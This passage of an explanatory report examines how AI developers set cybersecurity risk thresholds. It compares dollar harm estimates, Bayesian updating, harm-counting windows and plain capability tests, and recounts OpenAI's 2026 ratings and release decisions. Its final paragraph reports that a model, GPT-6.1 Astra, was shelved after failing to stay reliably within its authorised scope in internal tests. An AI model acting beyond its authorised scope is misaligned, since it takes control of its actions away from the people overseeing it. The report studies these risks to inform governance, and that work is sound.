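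The 60% is Mythos Preview's completion rate on The Last Ones, so the calculation assumes real companies are as easy to break into as AISI's weakly defended simulation. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied together the chances of success at each stage, mostly taken from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and got 8.4%. They do not resolve the sevenfold difference. Replacing the 60% with 8.4% for both kinds of attack it is applied to would lower the total to about $52 billion.

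The total falls so little because nearly three-quarters of it comes from the two lowest tiers of attacker, whose crimes include phishing and fraudulent emails to businesses. For the same reason, the estimate helps little in setting a threshold. A model that completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts would add about $55.9 billion, and one that never completed it would still add about $49.9 billion. Every model in the comparison, including those that fail the test, would add roughly fifty times the $1 billion limit or more.

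The calculation counts only the extra attempts that AI brings, which makes the total too low. If AI also raised the success rate of existing phishing attempts from the assumed 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. Anterola and colleagues also assume that AI does nothing for defenders, which makes the total too high. They calculate that the total would be $30.7 billion if defensive AI cancelled 75% of the added harm from the two lowest tiers.

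The paper takes its $1 billion limit from SB 53 and acknowledges that the law applies the limit to a single incident, while the paper applies it to a year's total harm. Most of that total comes from crimes that cost between $10,000 and $550,000 each, so a model could exceed the yearly limit without contributing to any event that counts as catastrophic under the law.

The calculation is more useful for comparing ways to release a model. The table shows the added harm under five release conditions. An API lets customers use the model on the developer's servers without getting a copy of it.

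| Release condition | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them. The table suggests that filters fall far short and that vetting customers would be enough, but this depends on assumptions about how well each measure works. For example, it assumes that vetting reduces the lowest tier's access by 99.9%. Anterola and colleagues cite no evidence for these figures and call them targets for an audit. An auditor would need to know how often unsuitable customers pass the checks, how often users bypass the model's refusals, and how well the company protects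 accounts and model weights. A developer could measure much of this, but not the number of future criminals.

### Updating the estimate as evidence arrives

A one-off estimate can go out of date within months. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables. Each variable has several possible states, and the links show how the state of one variable changes the probabilities for another. When researchers enter new evidence about one variable, software recalculates the probabilities for the others.

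The worm example can be treated as a very small network. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a new model raises TA2 capability to 25%, adding $1.17 billion in damage a year, and an 80% chance that it adds nothing. The expected added damage is then about $0.23 billion a year. The model then passes a demanding hacking test. The researchers think it had a 90% chance of passing if it gives the uplift and a 30% chance if it does not.

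Chance of uplift = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 43%

Expected added damage rises to $0.50 billion, which is at the limit. A trial with human participants then finds no clear benefit. If the researchers would expect this result 40% of the time with the uplift and 90% without it, the chance of uplift falls to 25% and the expected damage to $0.29 billion. This second step assumes that the test and the trial do not share a flaw. If they did, the network would need another link to account for it.

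Expert opinion enters the network in the same way. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observed cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. For example, an estimate that 30% of attacks succeed might count as 10 cases, 3 of them successful. If researchers then observe 20 real attacks and 2 succeed, the combined estimate is (3 + 2) / (10 + 20), or about 17%. The expert's opinion carries less weight as data accumulate. Weighting by confidence would give overconfident experts more influence, so weighting by past accuracy would be safer where somebody has measured it.

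A network also shows which variables affect the result most, so researchers know where better evidence would help. It replaces a strict yes-or-no cut-off with a probability that the model has crossed the limit. The developer still needs a rule for acting on that probability, and Jackson and colleagues list such rules among the things still missing from governance.

The proposal is at an early stage. Jackson and colleagues have built only small illustrative networks, and their published example concerns whether an employee opens a malicious email, a much narrower question than how much damage attacks cause in a year. They found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, so someone would have to choose figures like the 90% and 30% above. Researchers would also have to keep revising the networks' structure as attackers changed their methods, and they have no record of intolerable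 AI risks to check the results against.

### How many months of harm to count

The threshold also depends on the period over which a developer counts harm. In an appendix, Halstead and Righetti argue that developers setting thresholds should count the harm from misuse over only about 6 to 12 months, because after that attackers will probably have another model of similar ability.

They give two reasons. First, downloadable models appeared to be about six months behind the best ones, and attackers can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Second, regulation based on computing power becomes less effective over time. According to the estimates they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, and a dollar buys 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computation as it did the year before. Together, these imply that the cost of reaching that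 level falls by a factor of about 3 to 17 a year. Within a year, some developers could therefore match today's best models while staying below the legal limit on computation.

In the worm example, a model that adds $1.17 billion a year in harm would add about $0.59 billion in the six months before an equivalent model became available. Stronger safeguards could prevent only the harm from those six months. If the developer compared that harm with the same $0.5 billion, the threshold would rise from 11% to about 22%.

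The argument is reasonable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. A company that publishes its model for download cannot use it in the same way, because its own release gives attackers the alternative. The argument also becomes less convincing if every company relies on it, since each could discount later harm by arguing that a competitor would soon cause it anyway. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could likewise let total risk grow exponentially.

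### The case for a plain capability threshold

Because so many inputs to a harm estimate are disputed, a developer might do better to choose an ability that looks dangerous and add safeguards when a model shows it. Raman and colleagues, who want thresholds to reflect likelihood as well as capability, concede that measuring capability avoids the uncertainty that compounds in likelihood estimates. They also think that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. Evaluators are far more likely to agree on the result of a hacking test than on a forecast of how many criminals will want to use the model.

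A capability threshold can be numerical without including any estimate of harm. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the AI company Magic, whose threshold includes a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI's first draft framework suggested a high-risk rating for a model that more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

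Anterola and colleagues reach the same position despite their harm calculation. They propose a threshold with several steps. A model reaches the lowest step if it completes the test The Last Ones at all, using a fixed computing budget and a fixed set of tools, which no model had done before 2026. Higher steps cover discovering unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended targets without help. They say the threshold would stand even if someone revised their dollar figures. This matters because those figures put models over the limit whether or not they pass the test.

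Anterola and colleagues' rule for the lowest step has a statistical flaw. To avoid reacting to one lucky result, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But a single success is enough to put the lower end of this type of interval above zero. Whether a model meets the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 40% chance of completing the range at least once in 10 attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues do want the number of attempts fixed in advance, and a company could correct the remaining problem by requiring a minimum completion rate.

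Another advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can apply them faster than a panel can estimate harm. OpenAI's first Critical rating for cyber came just under seven months after its first High rating. By the time a panel had estimated the harm from one generation of models, a developer could be deciding whether to release the next.

A capability threshold still implies a decision about harm. If a company applies safeguards only once a model completes a cyber range, it accepts whatever damage weaker models do. Expert estimates can test that decision even if they are too imprecise to set the threshold. For example, if experts estimated that a model just below the threshold would add tens of billions of dollars in damage a year, the company would have good reason to lower the threshold or question the estimate.

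### Threshold decisions in 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex, launched on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber at launch. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents the rating as a precaution, which means OpenAI applies the safeguards without waiting for proof that the model has reached the threshold. This resembles Raman and colleagues' upper-bound rule, except that the uncertainty is about the model's ability rather than the damage.

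In April, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High based on its test results. Anterola and colleagues report that the company added safeguards, launched an access programme for trusted users and published the results. They contrast this with Claude Mythos Preview, which did better on The Last Ones and, in their view, also met OpenAI's definition of High, but triggered no formal procedure at Anthropic because the company had no cyber threshold.

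When Halstead and Righetti wrote their report, Anthropic had still not publicly released Mythos without strong safeguards, so a company can evidently restrict a dangerous model without a threshold. But without one, outsiders have no commitment to hold the company to when its next model is ready.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, citing test results and expert assessments. It also paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On September 1 it classified Astra as its first Critical model for cyber, and two days later it began releasing it to selected customers. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get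 the full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI defines High and Critical by what a model can do, so it could make all of these decisions without estimating the damage that would follow. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the worm report, is now OpenAI's Threat Modeling Lead, so harm estimates may play a larger part in future.

Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI divided access to the model, but still released it. In Anterola and colleagues' table, vetting customers reduces the estimated harm about 200-fold, which supports that approach in principle. The actual reduction depends on how many attackers pass the vetting and how many bypass the safeguards in the public version. A developer with a limit on added harm would have to measure both before it could say the release was within the limit.

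OpenAI based its next decision on a model's own behaviour rather than on what attackers might do with it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Neither SaferAI's nor GovAI's risk model could have supplied a limit for that case, because both start from a human attacker.
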